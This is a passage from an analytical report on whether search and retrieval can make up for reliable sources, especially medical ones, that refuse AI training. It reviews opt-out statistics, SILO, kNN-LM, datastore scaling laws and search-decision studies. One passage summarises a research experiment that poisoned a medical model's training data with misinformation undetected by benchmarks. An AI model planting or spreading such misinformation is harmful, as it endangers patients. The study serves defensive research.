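| Large (22–70 billion weights) | 67.0 | 62.9 (EuroLLM), 70.5 (K2-V2), 71.4 (OLMo 3), 71.6 (Marin) | 84.9 |

The small model shows that developers can respect opt-outs and still match other fully open models on general knowledge. The large model's lower ranking could mean that opt-outs hurt larger models more, but there are other explanations. Xu and colleagues think the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the weights, was probably too low for the original 70-billion-weight model. They also gave the new version only half the further training they had planned. About 40% of the original Apertus training text was not in English, and the training method hid some tokens to prevent verbatim memorisation. It is also unclear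 whether the opt-outs explain Qwen's lead, because Alibaba, which makes Qwen, does not release its training data.

Some developers exclude far more than robots.txt files disallow. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed pages with copyright notices, along with listed news outlets, publishers, e-book sites and academic publishers, whether or not these sources had opted out. Such rules affect medical text especially. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), 1,226 of 2,657 medical training articles (46%) had no licence that the developer considered permissive enough for a public release, though all came from an open-access collection. A model that follows strict licence rules could therefore lose much more medical text than the 8% figure suggests.

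### A missing fact, a missing skill and a worse source

A low compliance gap on average can hide different kinds of loss, and retrieval doesn't help equally with all of them.

The simplest loss is a missing fact, such as the liver warning. The *New York Times* questions mostly test for this kind of loss, and they show little or none. Facts in tables and lists are also in this category, because a system can retrieve a table, although the model still has to read it correctly.

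A missing skill, such as judging how much a clinical trial proves, is harder to replace. PubMedQA may measure such skills better than it measures factual knowledge. In the test's standard form, the model reads most of a research abstract and says whether the study's answer to a question is yes, no or maybe. If the 1.6-point gap is real, the model probably lost some of its ability to interpret medical text it is given. Its weaker resistance to misleading claims may also be a loss of skill.

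Research on books supports this. Books3, a collection of copyrighted books, disappeared from public download sites after complaints of infringement. According to *Stacked from One* (2026), models that continued training without it predicted the text of long documents less well, as measured by perplexity. The test documents included scientific papers and mathematical writing as well as books. The researchers suggest that this is because professional authors organise their writing well, while other training text is often less organised. But they did not test this explanation, and perplexity does not show whether a model would give worse answers.

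The third possibility is that the model learns from a worse source instead, as the patient's model does from forum posts. A retrieved passage then has to overcome a wrong belief as well as supply the fact, so the problem shifts from Loss to Deference. The usual benchmarks barely distinguish a wrong belief from no belief, because they mark an ignorant guess and a confident falsehood as equally wrong.

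### How far the balance of sources shifts

Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do, so a simple calculation suggests a large shift. Suppose that 100 documents discuss a topic, 80 of them reputable and 20 unreliable. If 60% of the reputable documents and 9.1% of the unreliable ones disappear, 32 reputable and about 18 unreliable documents remain:

unreliable share = (20 × 0.909) / (20 × 0.909 + 80 × 0.40) ≈ 18.2 / 50.2 ≈ 36%

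The share of unreliable documents rises from 20% to about 36%, or from one for every four reputable documents to more than one for every two.

The real shift is almost certainly smaller. This example removes half of all documents, whereas Fan and colleagues lost 8% of their tokens when they strictly enforced refusals. The difference arises partly because the 60% figure includes any refusal of any AI agent. A company that obeys only refusals of its own crawler loses less. For example, 52.5% of reputable news sites refused OpenAI's GPTBot. At that rate, the unreliable share in the example would be about 33% if 5% of misinformation sites also refused it.

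The 60% also comes from news sites, which opt out much more often than the rest of the web. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found opt-outs on only 1.3% of about 3.4 million reachable sites in several European countries' domains, from 0.7% in Germany's to 3.8% in the Czech Republic's. Among sites that refused particular crawlers, only 18% to 53%, depending on the country, also refused Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot. Common Crawl can still collect the rest, so anyone who trains on its archive without checking for other refusals can still use them. Many reputable documents on a medical topic come from universities, hospitals and public agencies, and the rate for news sites may not predict theirs well.

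A site's refusal does not always keep its pages out of the training data. Old crawls still contain pages collected before the refusal unless a developer removes them, as the Apertus team did. Some crawlers also ignore refusals. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports an experiment that tried three robots.txt files in turn on one busy website, and compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Some refused text also gets in through copies on other sites.

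Developers also filter their training text for quality, which changes the mix of sources before opt-outs have any effect. Most of Apertus 1.5's training text in other languages came from the 10% of documents that an automated classifier rated highest. Such filters probably remove a lot of junk, but they may keep well-written false articles because they rate the writing, not the accuracy of the claims.

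Some parts of the training data can shift more than the average, though. *terms.txt* (2026) cites figures showing that by April 2024, restrictions covered just over 5% of the tokens in several large web collections, but more than a quarter of those from the most actively maintained sites. On a narrow topic, opt-outs can remove every reliable source. If one journal article and ten forum posts discuss the two drugs, and the journal opts out, the unreliable share rises from 91% to 100%.

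### When false text stays in

Even a small amount of false training text may matter in medicine. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review that summarises the experiment, harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

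This was a simulated attack in which the researchers inserted false text. Ordinary web text already contains far more than 0.001% misinformation, yet models trained on it still answer most medical questions well. The likely explanation is that a few false documents can matter a lot on a subject that few true ones discuss, but have little effect where thousands of true ones contradict them. If so, the share of unreliable text across the whole web is a poor guide to the risk on any one subject, and the most harmful opt-outs would be those that remove the last good source on a subject.

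Since benchmark scores did not change despite the deliberately planted misinformation, broad tests could also miss harm from opt-outs on narrow subjects. The compliance gap of about zero was measured on general knowledge, so it is much weaker evidence about what models lose on subjects like rare drug interactions.

Alber and colleagues also built a safeguard that checks a model's medical statements against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and other medical terms. It caught 91.9% of the harmful statements, and 81.3% of the statements it flagged were harmful. But such a check depends on what is in the database, so it could not confirm the liver warning until somebody added the finding.

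When models repeat false health claims, they often make the claims more convincing. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a research review, reports that models add causes and scientific-sounding explanations. The patient might therefore get a plausible account, found in no forum post, of how the body processes the two drugs separately.

Allowing training on the journal might not have prevented this, since one article would have had to outweigh years of posts. If it hadn't, both models would have answered her question wrong, and the compliance gap on that question would have been zero.

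## How much of the loss retrieval makes up

Suppose the journal refuses AI training but lets search tools open its articles, and the patient's model runs a search. The Recovery premise then holds only if the retrieved text helps the model about as much as training on it would have. Researchers have tested this mainly with small models, and mostly on general web text rather than reliable sources that refuse training.

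### The experiment that would answer the question

The ideal experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether they trained on the refusing sources. Testing each model with and without retrieval from those sources gives four results. Without retrieval, the model that didn't train on the sources is the starting point. With retrieval, it is what the replacement argument proposes. The model that did train on them, without retrieval, is the standard to match. Adding retrieval to that model shows what developers could achieve if publishers refused nothing.

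Three of these results give the share of the gap that retrieval closes:

share closed = (P_out − P_out+retrieval) / (P_out − P_in)

P is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. "Out" and "in" mean that the sources were left out of or included in the training text. If the model trained without the sources has a perplexity of 20, retrieval lowers it to 11, and the model trained with them has a perplexity of 10, then retrieval closes (20 − 11) / (20 − 10) = 90% of the gap.

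This share can mislead when the gap is close to zero, as the compliance gap was on general knowledge, because the formula then divides by a number near zero and noise can produce any percentage. The share also leaves out the fully trained model with retrieval. If retrieval takes that model from 10 to 8, the model trained without the refusing sources is still 3 points worse when both can search (11 against 8). Most AI products can now search, so this difference probably matters more to users than the 90%.

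Several studies cover parts of this design. Fan and colleagues measured the compliance gap in models without retrieval. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) reports all four results, but its fully trained model came from another project and was trained on different data. Singh and colleagues compared datastores of text that a model had trained on with datastores of text that it had not. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests retrieval from the models' own training text.

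| Condition | Fan and colleagues | Min and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | Fang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text left out, no retrieval | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text left out, retrieval | No | Yes | Yes | Partly, in a side test |
| Text included, no retrieval | Yes | Yes, different collection | Estimated from a curve | Yes |
| Text included, retrieval | No | Yes, different collection | Yes, with other documents | Yes |

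### SILO, the first direct attempt

Min and colleagues divided text by legal risk. They trained models with 1.3 billion weights only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and put copyrighted and private text in datastores that the models consulted when answering. An owner can withdraw a document from a datastore at any time, but nobody can reliably remove it from a model's weights.

The retrieval tests used a restricted model whose training text was 59% computer code, 27% legal documents and only 0.2% news. They compared it with Pythia, a fully trained model of similar size that learned from the Pile, a broad collection of books, web pages and scientific papers. Without retrieval, the restricted model's perplexity averaged 17.3 across 14 kinds of text, and Pythia's averaged 11.4. This gap is far wider than the compliance gap because the restricted model's training text lacked nearly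 all ordinary prose, while opt-outs removed 8% of tokens.

They then tried two kinds of retrieval on eight of these kinds of text, which they classed as different from the training text. In one, the system found the most similar block of text in the datastore and placed it in the model's input, much as search tools do now. The other was kNN-LM, short for "k-nearest-neighbour language model", which changes the model's predictions directly. For every position in the datastore, kNN-LM stores a vector that represents the preceding text, together with the token that came next. When the model is about to write a token, the system finds the stored positions whose preceding text is most similar and checks what followed them. It then mixes the two predictions:

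P(y | x) = λ · P_model(y | x) + (1 − λ) · P_kNN(y | x)

P_kNN(y | x) ∝ sum of exp(−distance) over the neighbours that were followed by y

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible next token, and λ is the weight on the model's own prediction, a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose the text so far is "taken together, these drugs can damage the". The model gives "liver" a probability of 2%, the neighbours give it 60%, and λ is 0.7. The mixed probability of "liver" is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.60, or about 19%.

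| Text | No retrieval | Passage in the input | kNN-LM | Pythia | Share closed by kNN-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 210% |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 135% |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 | 52% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 | 52% |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 | 28% |
| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 91% |

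SILO's best-known result, that retrieval closed 90% of the gap, comes from the last row. But in that average, large gains on some texts offset shortfalls on others. With each text capped at 100%, the average across the eight is about 76%. For Wikipedia and the grant abstracts, which most resemble the reliable reference sources in question, kNN-LM closed only about half the gap. Placing passages in the input closed just 27% of the gap on average.

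The datastores also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Each kind of text had its own datastore from the same source, so the system looked for news in a store of news and for clinical notes in a store of clinical notes. In a test with the Harry Potter novels, retrieval helped much more when the datastore included text on the same subject by the same author. Without retrieval, the restricted model's average perplexity on a Harry Potter book was 17.4. A datastore of other books lowered it only to 16.5, but one that included the other six Harry Potter novels lowered it to 12.9, compared with 10.1 for Pythia.

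Retrieval also improved Pythia, which outperformed the restricted model when both used retrieval. To find out why, Min and colleagues replaced parts of the restricted system with parts from Pythia. Using Pythia for the model's own prediction helped a great deal, much more than using it to choose the neighbours. So most of the remaining weakness lay in what the restricted model had learned, and better search would not have removed it.

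### Why better prediction is not the same as better answers

Perplexity averages over every token in a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual next token

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. Most tokens in a medical article are words such as "of", "patients" and "significant", which don't state a finding. A model can predict these words much better after seeing other medical articles, so its perplexity on the liver article could fall a lot even if it still named the wrong organ.

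Min and colleagues checked their result on ten classification tasks. Retrieval raised the restricted model's average accuracy from 57.0% to 71.1%, about the same as Pythia's 70.8%. But most of these tasks involve deciding whether a review is positive or what an article is about, which a model can often do by matching patterns in the wording.

Other researchers found limits to kNN-LM. *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that it lowers perplexity but can make freely written text worse. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the benefit shrinks as models grow. kNN-LM lowered perplexity by 2.29 points for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights, but by only 0.80 points for one with 774 million.

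Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, directly tested whether a good datastore could make up for poor training text. They added kNN-LM to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. With a datastore built largely from Wikipedia, news and reviews, Llama 2's perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 10.6 to 9.7. But its score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that Wikipedia can answer, fell from 23.2 to 22.5, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8 to 12.1.

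Poor search explains only part of this. In another test, Geng and colleagues made sure the right answer was always among the neighbours. Perplexity on Natural Questions fell from 112.6 to 8.9, but accuracy rose only from 23.6% to 46.4%. Irrelevant neighbours can raise the probability of a wrong answer, and some questions need facts from two places. For example, one question asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*. The system retrieved actors from *Stargate SG-1* without checking which had also been in *Twin Peaks*.

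These results are stronger evidence against kNN-LM than against retrieval in general. Current search tools put whole passages in the model's input, so the model can combine information from them. SILO's weak result with this method came from a small model given one block of text, chosen by keyword matching. The method has since worked much better with larger models and better retrievers.

### Trading training text for a datastore

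Singh and colleagues did the most systematic study of how retrieval interacts with training. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of DCLM, a filtered collection of general web pages. They built some datastores from pages the models had trained on and others from held-out pages. For each question, the retriever supplied five passages of about 900 tokens, enough to reach the limit of what the models could read at once. The nine question sets covered science, common sense and general facts.

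They summarised the results in a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs. L is the model's perplexity on the correct answer, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and R is the number of datastore tokens, all three in billions:

L(N, D, R) = L₀ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β) − C·N^(−δ)·(D/10N)^(−ζ)·log(1 + ηR)

| Part of the formula | What it represents |
|---|---|
| L₀ | Perplexity that would remain with unlimited size and training |
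| A·N^(−α) | Extra perplexity because the model is small |
| B·D^(−β) | Extra perplexity because it trained on limited text |
| C·log(1 + ηR) | The reduction from a datastore of size R |
| N^(−δ) | How the reduction depends on model size; if δ is positive, small models gain more |
| (D/10N)^(−ζ) | How it depends on training per weight; if ζ is positive, lightly trained models gain more |

On Natural Questions, δ is 0.60 and ζ is 0.26. Retrieval reduces perplexity about four times as much for a model ten times smaller with the same amount of training per weight, and about 1.8 times as much for a model with a tenth of the training per weight. Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine sets. Singh and colleagues tested the formula on results they had kept out of the fit. Its average error was 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a simpler version in which retrieval helps every model equally.

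The size of the datastore mattered little. Across the experiments, a datastore with one token per weight (1 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights) already gave a median of 91% of the largest observed gain. Making it up to 20 times larger added only the rest. The fitted value of η, which sets how quickly the gain rises as the datastore grows, was the highest the fit allowed. At that value, going from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens increases the gain by only about a sixth.

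A small datastore may not be enough for the patient. Singh and colleagues filled their datastores with random samples of web pages, so a small sample already covered the common subjects and a larger one mostly repeated them. A random sample would almost certainly miss a finding that only one article reports. Answering a question about such a finding depends on whether the datastore contains that article, which is hard to tell from the total number of tokens.

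On factual questions, the retrieved passages were often on the right topic but did not always contain the answer. Sometimes a passage supplied the missing detail. Asked what year the first Australian prime minister was elected, one model answered 1977 without retrieval and 1901, the correct year, with it.

### Looking up text the model has already read

Unexpectedly, for models with 728 million to 3 billion weights, a datastore of pages from their own training text provided 72–92% of the gain from a datastore of pages held out of training. Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the models text again rather than from the text being new.

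This result partly supports the argument that retrieval can replace training. Looking up those pages would have added little if training had stored their contents well, so a publisher that refuses training may withhold less from the weights than the size of its archive suggests. But the result also raises the standard that retrieval alone must meet, because a model trained on the journal would benefit from looking it up too.

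Fang and colleagues found the same effect in much larger models, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion weights. They let each model search the collections it had trained on and scored it on the MMLU exam. They then estimated how much more computing power it would take to train a model to reach the same score without retrieval.

| Model size (weights) | MMLU without retrieval | MMLU with retrieval | Equivalent increase in training compute |
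|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 times |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 times |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 times |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 times |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 times |

The average increase is 4.9 times, though retrieval helped the largest model less. Some of the exam's questions appear in the training collections, which could have inflated the scores, but removing documents that overlapped with them hardly changed the results. Even the largest model had failed to learn, or could not recall, a good deal of its training data. This fits the evidence that strong models store many rare facts they cannot produce when asked directly.

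Emadi's critical review *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (September 2026) distinguishes three reasons why retrieval might help. It may supply new information, give the model better access to information it already has, or simply add text that leads the model to do more processing before it answers. Only new information can replace a source that was never in training. Singh and colleagues come closest to isolating its effect, but their new pages came from the same web collection as the old ones. Most of those pages probably contained little that was not already elsewhere in the models' training data.

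### How many training tokens a datastore can replace

Singh and colleagues also calculated a substitution rate, which is the number of training tokens that each datastore token saves:

substitution rate = (D_equivalent − D) / R

D is the number of tokens the model trained on. D_equivalent is the number a model of the same size would need to do equally well without retrieval. Suppose a model trained on 20 billion tokens, with a datastore of 2 billion, performs as well as one trained on 26 billion without retrieval. The rate is (26 − 20) / 2 = 3, so each datastore token replaces three training tokens.

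With very little training, the rate was below one, and retrieval was a poor substitute. The rate passed one at about five training tokens per weight (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4), or about 15 billion tokens for a model with 3 billion weights. On Natural Questions, it rose from 0.2 at one training token per weight to 2.7 at ten and 13.6 at a hundred. Current models are trained far beyond five tokens per weight. The smaller Apertus model, for instance, was trained on up to 1,900 tokens per weight, more than ten times the highest ratio Singh and colleagues tested.

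A small improvement can produce a high rate. Late in training, another billion tokens barely helps, so even a slight gain from retrieval matches the gain from many billions of training tokens. This is one reason the rate on CommonsenseQA averaged 678. D_equivalent also comes from a curve fitted to the models without retrieval. In the ideal experiment, the researchers would have trained a second model on the same pages they put in the datastore, but they did not.

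The rate also counts all text equally. Training on another billion general web tokens would not teach a model the liver finding, whatever average perplexity the curve predicts. Emadi warns that datastore tokens and training tokens are not interchangeable across retrieval methods, because a datastore's value depends on its contents, the retriever and the model's ability to use the retrieved passages.

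In 2024, Shao and colleagues showed that a small model with a large datastore could outperform bigger models without one on questions that depend on knowledge. They also said that indexing text takes less computing power than training on it, but that depends on the sizes of the retriever and the model. Singh and colleagues used a retriever with 8 billion weights, and indexing took about 12 times as much computing power as training their smallest model but only a quarter as much as training their largest. Retrieval also adds computation to every question, because the model has to read the passages each time.

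### Smaller models gain likelihood, larger models gain accuracy

The scaling law describes the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. By that measure, small, lightly trained models gained more from retrieval than large, heavily trained ones. Singh and colleagues found the reverse when they fitted the same formula to the share of wrong answers on six multiple-choice tests.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. A small model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and a wrong one 5%. Retrieval raises these to 4% and 10%. The correct answer is now four times as likely, but the model still outputs the wrong one. A larger model starts at 30% for the correct answer and 35% for the wrong one, and retrieval changes these to 40% and 30%. The correct answer is only a third more likely than before, but the model now outputs it.

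Accuracy matters more to users than likelihood, so the reversal suggests that retrieval could be more useful in today's large models than the likelihood results imply. However, multiple-choice tests include the right answer among the options. On Natural Questions and SimpleQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, the share of wrong answers hardly varied across the experiments, and Singh and colleagues could not fit a stable law to it. These open questions are much closer to the patient's than multiple-choice questions are. The best evidence on the general trade-off therefore doesn't show that retrieval recovers specific facts.

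### When the datastore contains the right page

A side test by Fang and colleagues does show this. They gave Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, the questions in SimpleQA, which have short, checkable answers and are hard to answer from memory. Without retrieval, it got 1.5% right. The researchers then changed only the contents of the datastore:

| Datastore | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A standard copy of Wikipedia from 2023 | 55.4% |
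| A newer copy that keeps tables and information boxes | 69.0% |
| The newer copy plus more than a trillion tokens of other text | 73.7% |
| The newer copy plus the pages that SimpleQA lists as sources | 85.2% |

A trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and mathematics added 4.7 points, while the specific source pages added 16.2. Only a small fraction of the source pages outside Wikipedia are in Common Crawl, so models trained on its archive would have missed most of them. Of these studies, this one is closest to the patient's case, in which an essential source is absent from ordinary training text but available to a search tool. It suggests retrieval can recover a missing fact very well if the system has access to the right page.

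Fang and colleagues did not train a model on the source pages, so the result can't show what share of a training gap retrieval closed. SimpleQA's writers also chose questions that those pages clearly answer, and a patient's question may not match an article's wording as closely. Even on these questions, the model got about 15% wrong. The difference between the two Wikipedia copies also shows that a system can have permission to read a page and still lose a fact if its software discards the table that contains it.

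The test also supports separating text to train on from text to look up, since a collection that is worse for training can be just as useful for retrieval. In earlier training experiments, models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the collection used to measure the compliance gap, scored 42.9% on MMLU, compared with 53.4% for models trained on DCLM. When the two collections served as datastores for Llama 3.1, the scores were 76.6% with FineWeb-Edu and 76.4% with DCLM.

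### Models built to keep facts out of their weights

All these experiments added retrieval to a model that had learned facts in the usual way. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) instead trained models from the start to look facts up. They later changed the models' name from "large memory" to "limited memory" language models, which describes the weights better.

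Before training, a program marks specific facts in the training text. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, it inserts a lookup for "Napoleon, birth date" just before the date and stores the date in a database. During training, the model learns to write the lookup but is not penalised for failing to predict the date that comes back, so training does little to make it memorise the date. When the finished model writes a lookup, the system fetches the value and the model continues from there.

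Zhao and colleagues applied this to about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and obtained 54.6 million facts. They had models write short biographies and measured the share of statements that a trusted source supported. An ordinary model with 382 million weights scored 14.0%. The lookup model of the same size scored 31.9%, close to the 34.0% of a Llama 2 model about 18 times larger, but it scored only 12.8% with its database switched off. The two small models did equally well on general language tests, so keeping facts out of the weights did not seem to harm language ability.

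This design could help with sources that people want to correct or withdraw, because deleting an entry removes the fact at once. It does not yet help with sources that opt out of training. Zhao and colleagues built the database from the same Wikipedia text they used for training, so they never tested a source that the model had not been trained on. The database also holds only short facts about named things. An entry such as "Drug A with drug B: liver damage" would fit, but the number of patients and the doses would be harder to include.

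Retrieval of any kind is less suited to replacing a missing skill. Singh and colleagues found almost no benefit on school mathematics problems, because searches tended to return worksheets, forum posts and product listings. Fang and colleagues found that retrieval helped more with harder mathematics. It raised Llama 3.1's score from 48.7% to 56.8%, although many of the test problems were already in the datastore. When they tested their own models without the overlapping documents, the gain was smaller but still substantial.

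*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative to retrieval for publishers that object mainly to losing control of their text. Each data owner takes a copy of a shared public model and trains an extra module on its own text, without handing the text over. The shared parts stay fixed so that modules from different owners can work together later. A router then selects which modules to use for each token. Removing an owner's module removes everything the model learned from that owner's text.

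Adding modules for mathematics, code and educational text raised the average score across 24 tasks from 36.9 to 47.8. A similar model trained on all the text together, with twice the computing power, scored 51.5, so the modules closed about 75% of the gap. On mathematics, they raised the score from 8.1 to 50.7, compared with 53.4 for joint training. No retrieval experiment in this report comes close to that improvement in skill. In a larger version, switching off the news module made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

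A publisher would still have to agree to training, and the model could reproduce some of its text. When Shi and colleagues gave the combined model the openings of 10,000 documents from its mathematics collection, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. The amount of text needed is another obstacle. Each owner in their experiment trained its module on 50 billion tokens, whereas the nine medical sites in the compliance gap experiment supplied about 10 billion in total. A single journal would probably have to share a module with many others, and it could not then withdraw its articles without affecting theirs.

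## Whether the model knows when to search and when a passage is not enough

In the experiments where retrieval recovered missing facts, every question triggered a search. In most AI products, the model decides whether to search. The Recovery premise therefore also requires a model to search when its weights lack the answer, and to detect when the results aren't enough to answer the question.

### Judging its own knowledge

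A search takes time and money and can bring back misleading text, so it is worth running only if it improves the chance of a right answer enough:

search if P(right with search) − P(right from memory) > cost of searching

P(right from memory) is the difficult term to estimate, because the model has to judge how reliable its own answer would be. When it knows little about a subject, there are often signs, such as several answers having similar probabilities or repeated attempts giving different answers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for one person over repeated attempts.

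The patient's question may produce no such sign. A model trained on years of forum posts that call the drug combination harmless would probably say so every time, with high confidence. A model that had read nothing about the combination would have more reason to search, so it might give her the better answer. The loss of a reliable source is therefore harder to deal with when the model has learned about the topic from worse sources than when it has read nothing about it.

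Early research used a signal from outside the model to decide when to search. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) wrote 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and measured each subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a version of GPT-3 got 19% right, barely more than a much smaller model's 16%. Across all the questions, giving GPT-3 a retrieved paragraph corrected 17% of its answers but made another 10% wrong. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the corrected cases but only 14% of the cases where a right answer became wrong.

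Mallen and colleagues then retrieved text only for questions about subjects below a popularity threshold, which they set separately for each type of question. Their best version answered 46.5% of questions correctly, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. Newer models know far more rare facts, so the thresholds would be different now.

Popularity would be a poor guide to whether the patient's question needs a search, because both of her drugs are common and only the finding about them is rare. A developer could still set the threshold so that every question about drug interactions triggers a search. That would work better than relying on the model's confidence, but someone has to decide in advance which types of question need a search.

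### When products search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when commercial models use their makers' own search tools. They wrote 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 about news from two days in November 2025, which was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Each question had four possible answers and a fifth option, "not enough information". Faults in the experiment make the search results for two of the five models unreliable. The other three behaved very differently:

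| Model | Searched on general knowledge | Searched on news | News questions with a time cue | News questions without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 92% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 90% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 20% | 34% | 2% |

Mistral Small answered correctly in 38 of the 39 cases where it searched for news. In the 152 cases where it didn't search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times and gave a wrong answer 20 times. A search would probably have found the missing information in many of the cases where it declined to answer, so a model can report that it lacks information and still not search.

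The time cues, which are words such as "recent" or a year, appeared in 58% of the news questions but in only one general-knowledge question, so some of what looks like self-knowledge is a response to wording. The patient's question contains no such cue. Even the 77–82% in the last column may be too high for her question, because the models had read nothing about the events in those questions, whereas her model has already learned an answer.

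The study is small, with one run per question, and it used cheaper models from 2025. Most of the models were told to search only for current information or obscure facts they did not know, but GPT-5 mini was mistakenly not given that instruction.

### What a search adds and what it spoils

Search improved the better products' accuracy on the news questions, raising GPT-5 mini's from 37% to 83% and Grok 4 Fast's from 24% to 83%. Much of the gain came from questions they had declined to answer without search.

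Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) also included unanswerable questions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Half of their 1,188 questions asked about something unknown, contained a false premise or left out necessary information. The right response to these was to decline, ask for clarification or point out the problem. The other half were similar but answerable. The researchers tested nine models on all the questions, with and without a tool that searched Wikipedia.

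| Type of question | Right answers, without → with search | Right refusals, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% |
| Missing information | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% |

Here "right answers" means correct answers to the answerable counterparts of each type. Search helped the models answer these but made them worse at recognising questions they should not answer. Much of the average drop in refusals on false-premise questions comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose refusal rate fell from 83.4% to 33.7%. Without it, the average drop is about 4 points instead of 9.

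When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini run up to 19 searches per question, the number of correct answers stopped rising after about seven searches, while the number of unanswerable questions it correctly refused kept falling. They suggest that models treat an unanswerable question as one that needs more searching.

If retrieval is to replace training, searching too often is still a less serious error than searching too rarely, because an unnecessary search usually costs only a little money. When the model fails to run a search it needs, the patient gets an answer based on the forum posts in its training data.

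### Training a model to decide

Developers often teach models to search by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program rewards good results. The reward strongly affects how often the model searches. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that was rewarded during training only for right answers. The model searched for every question, including the 28% it could have answered from memory.

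Subtracting a little from the reward for each search caused the opposite problem. In a model with 3 billion weights, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 33.2%, because the model skipped searches it needed. Lin and colleagues therefore trained the decision separately. They had the model answer each training question several times from memory and calculated its success rate:

p = right answers from memory / number of attempts

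If p was at least 0.5, they labelled the question "no search needed" and then rewarded the model for predicting the label. Accuracy recovered to 36.0%, with 34–38% fewer searches than always searching.

This model still made poor decisions about when to search. When it chose to rely on memory, it was right only 45% of the time, though the test was strict about the wording of answers. A similar version of Llama was right 53% of the time. About half of the skipped searches were therefore mistakes, or at least left the model without the expected answer. Lin and colleagues tested models with no more than 7 billion weights, and larger ones may be better at judging what they know.

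A model's need to search also changes as it learns. *SAAS* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the current model's attempts with and without search throughout training, instead of deciding at the start which questions need search.

All these methods need questions with known correct answers. They can teach a model to search on subjects where it would answer confidently but wrongly from memory, but only if the trainers know those answers are wrong. If the trainers took their answer about the two drugs from the forums, they would teach the model that it didn't need to search.

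Reinforcement learning can also make models less likely to say when a search has failed. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model before and after training that rewarded right answers, using 80 questions that each required several facts. Accuracy rose from 41% to 51%, but "I don't know" responses fell from about 19% to 4%. The trained model gave eight more right answers and four more wrong ones.

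Liu and colleagues tried rewarding a model for saying "I don't know" when every attempt at a question had failed, giving it half the reward for a right answer. The model learned to give up on hard questions. The method worked better when they mostly withheld this reward until accuracy stopped improving, then gave it only for questions where the model's attempts had settled on a few answers.

### A relevant passage that does not settle the question

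Suppose the model does search, but finds only an article on how the heart drug affects the liver when taken alone. The article is relevant, yet it can't tell the patient whether adding the antifungal is safe. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, defined the distinction precisely. For a question Q and retrieved text C:

C is sufficient for Q if some plausible answer to Q follows from the information in C

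A passage that says Ali lives in Paris is not enough to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be enough if it also said that he took the train to Marseille. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is also not enough.

The definition of sufficiency does not require the answer to be true. A forum post that says "these two are fine together" is sufficient for the patient's question, so a check for sufficiency would accept it. If the search returned both the post and the journal article, the check might label the results insufficient because the two contradict each other.

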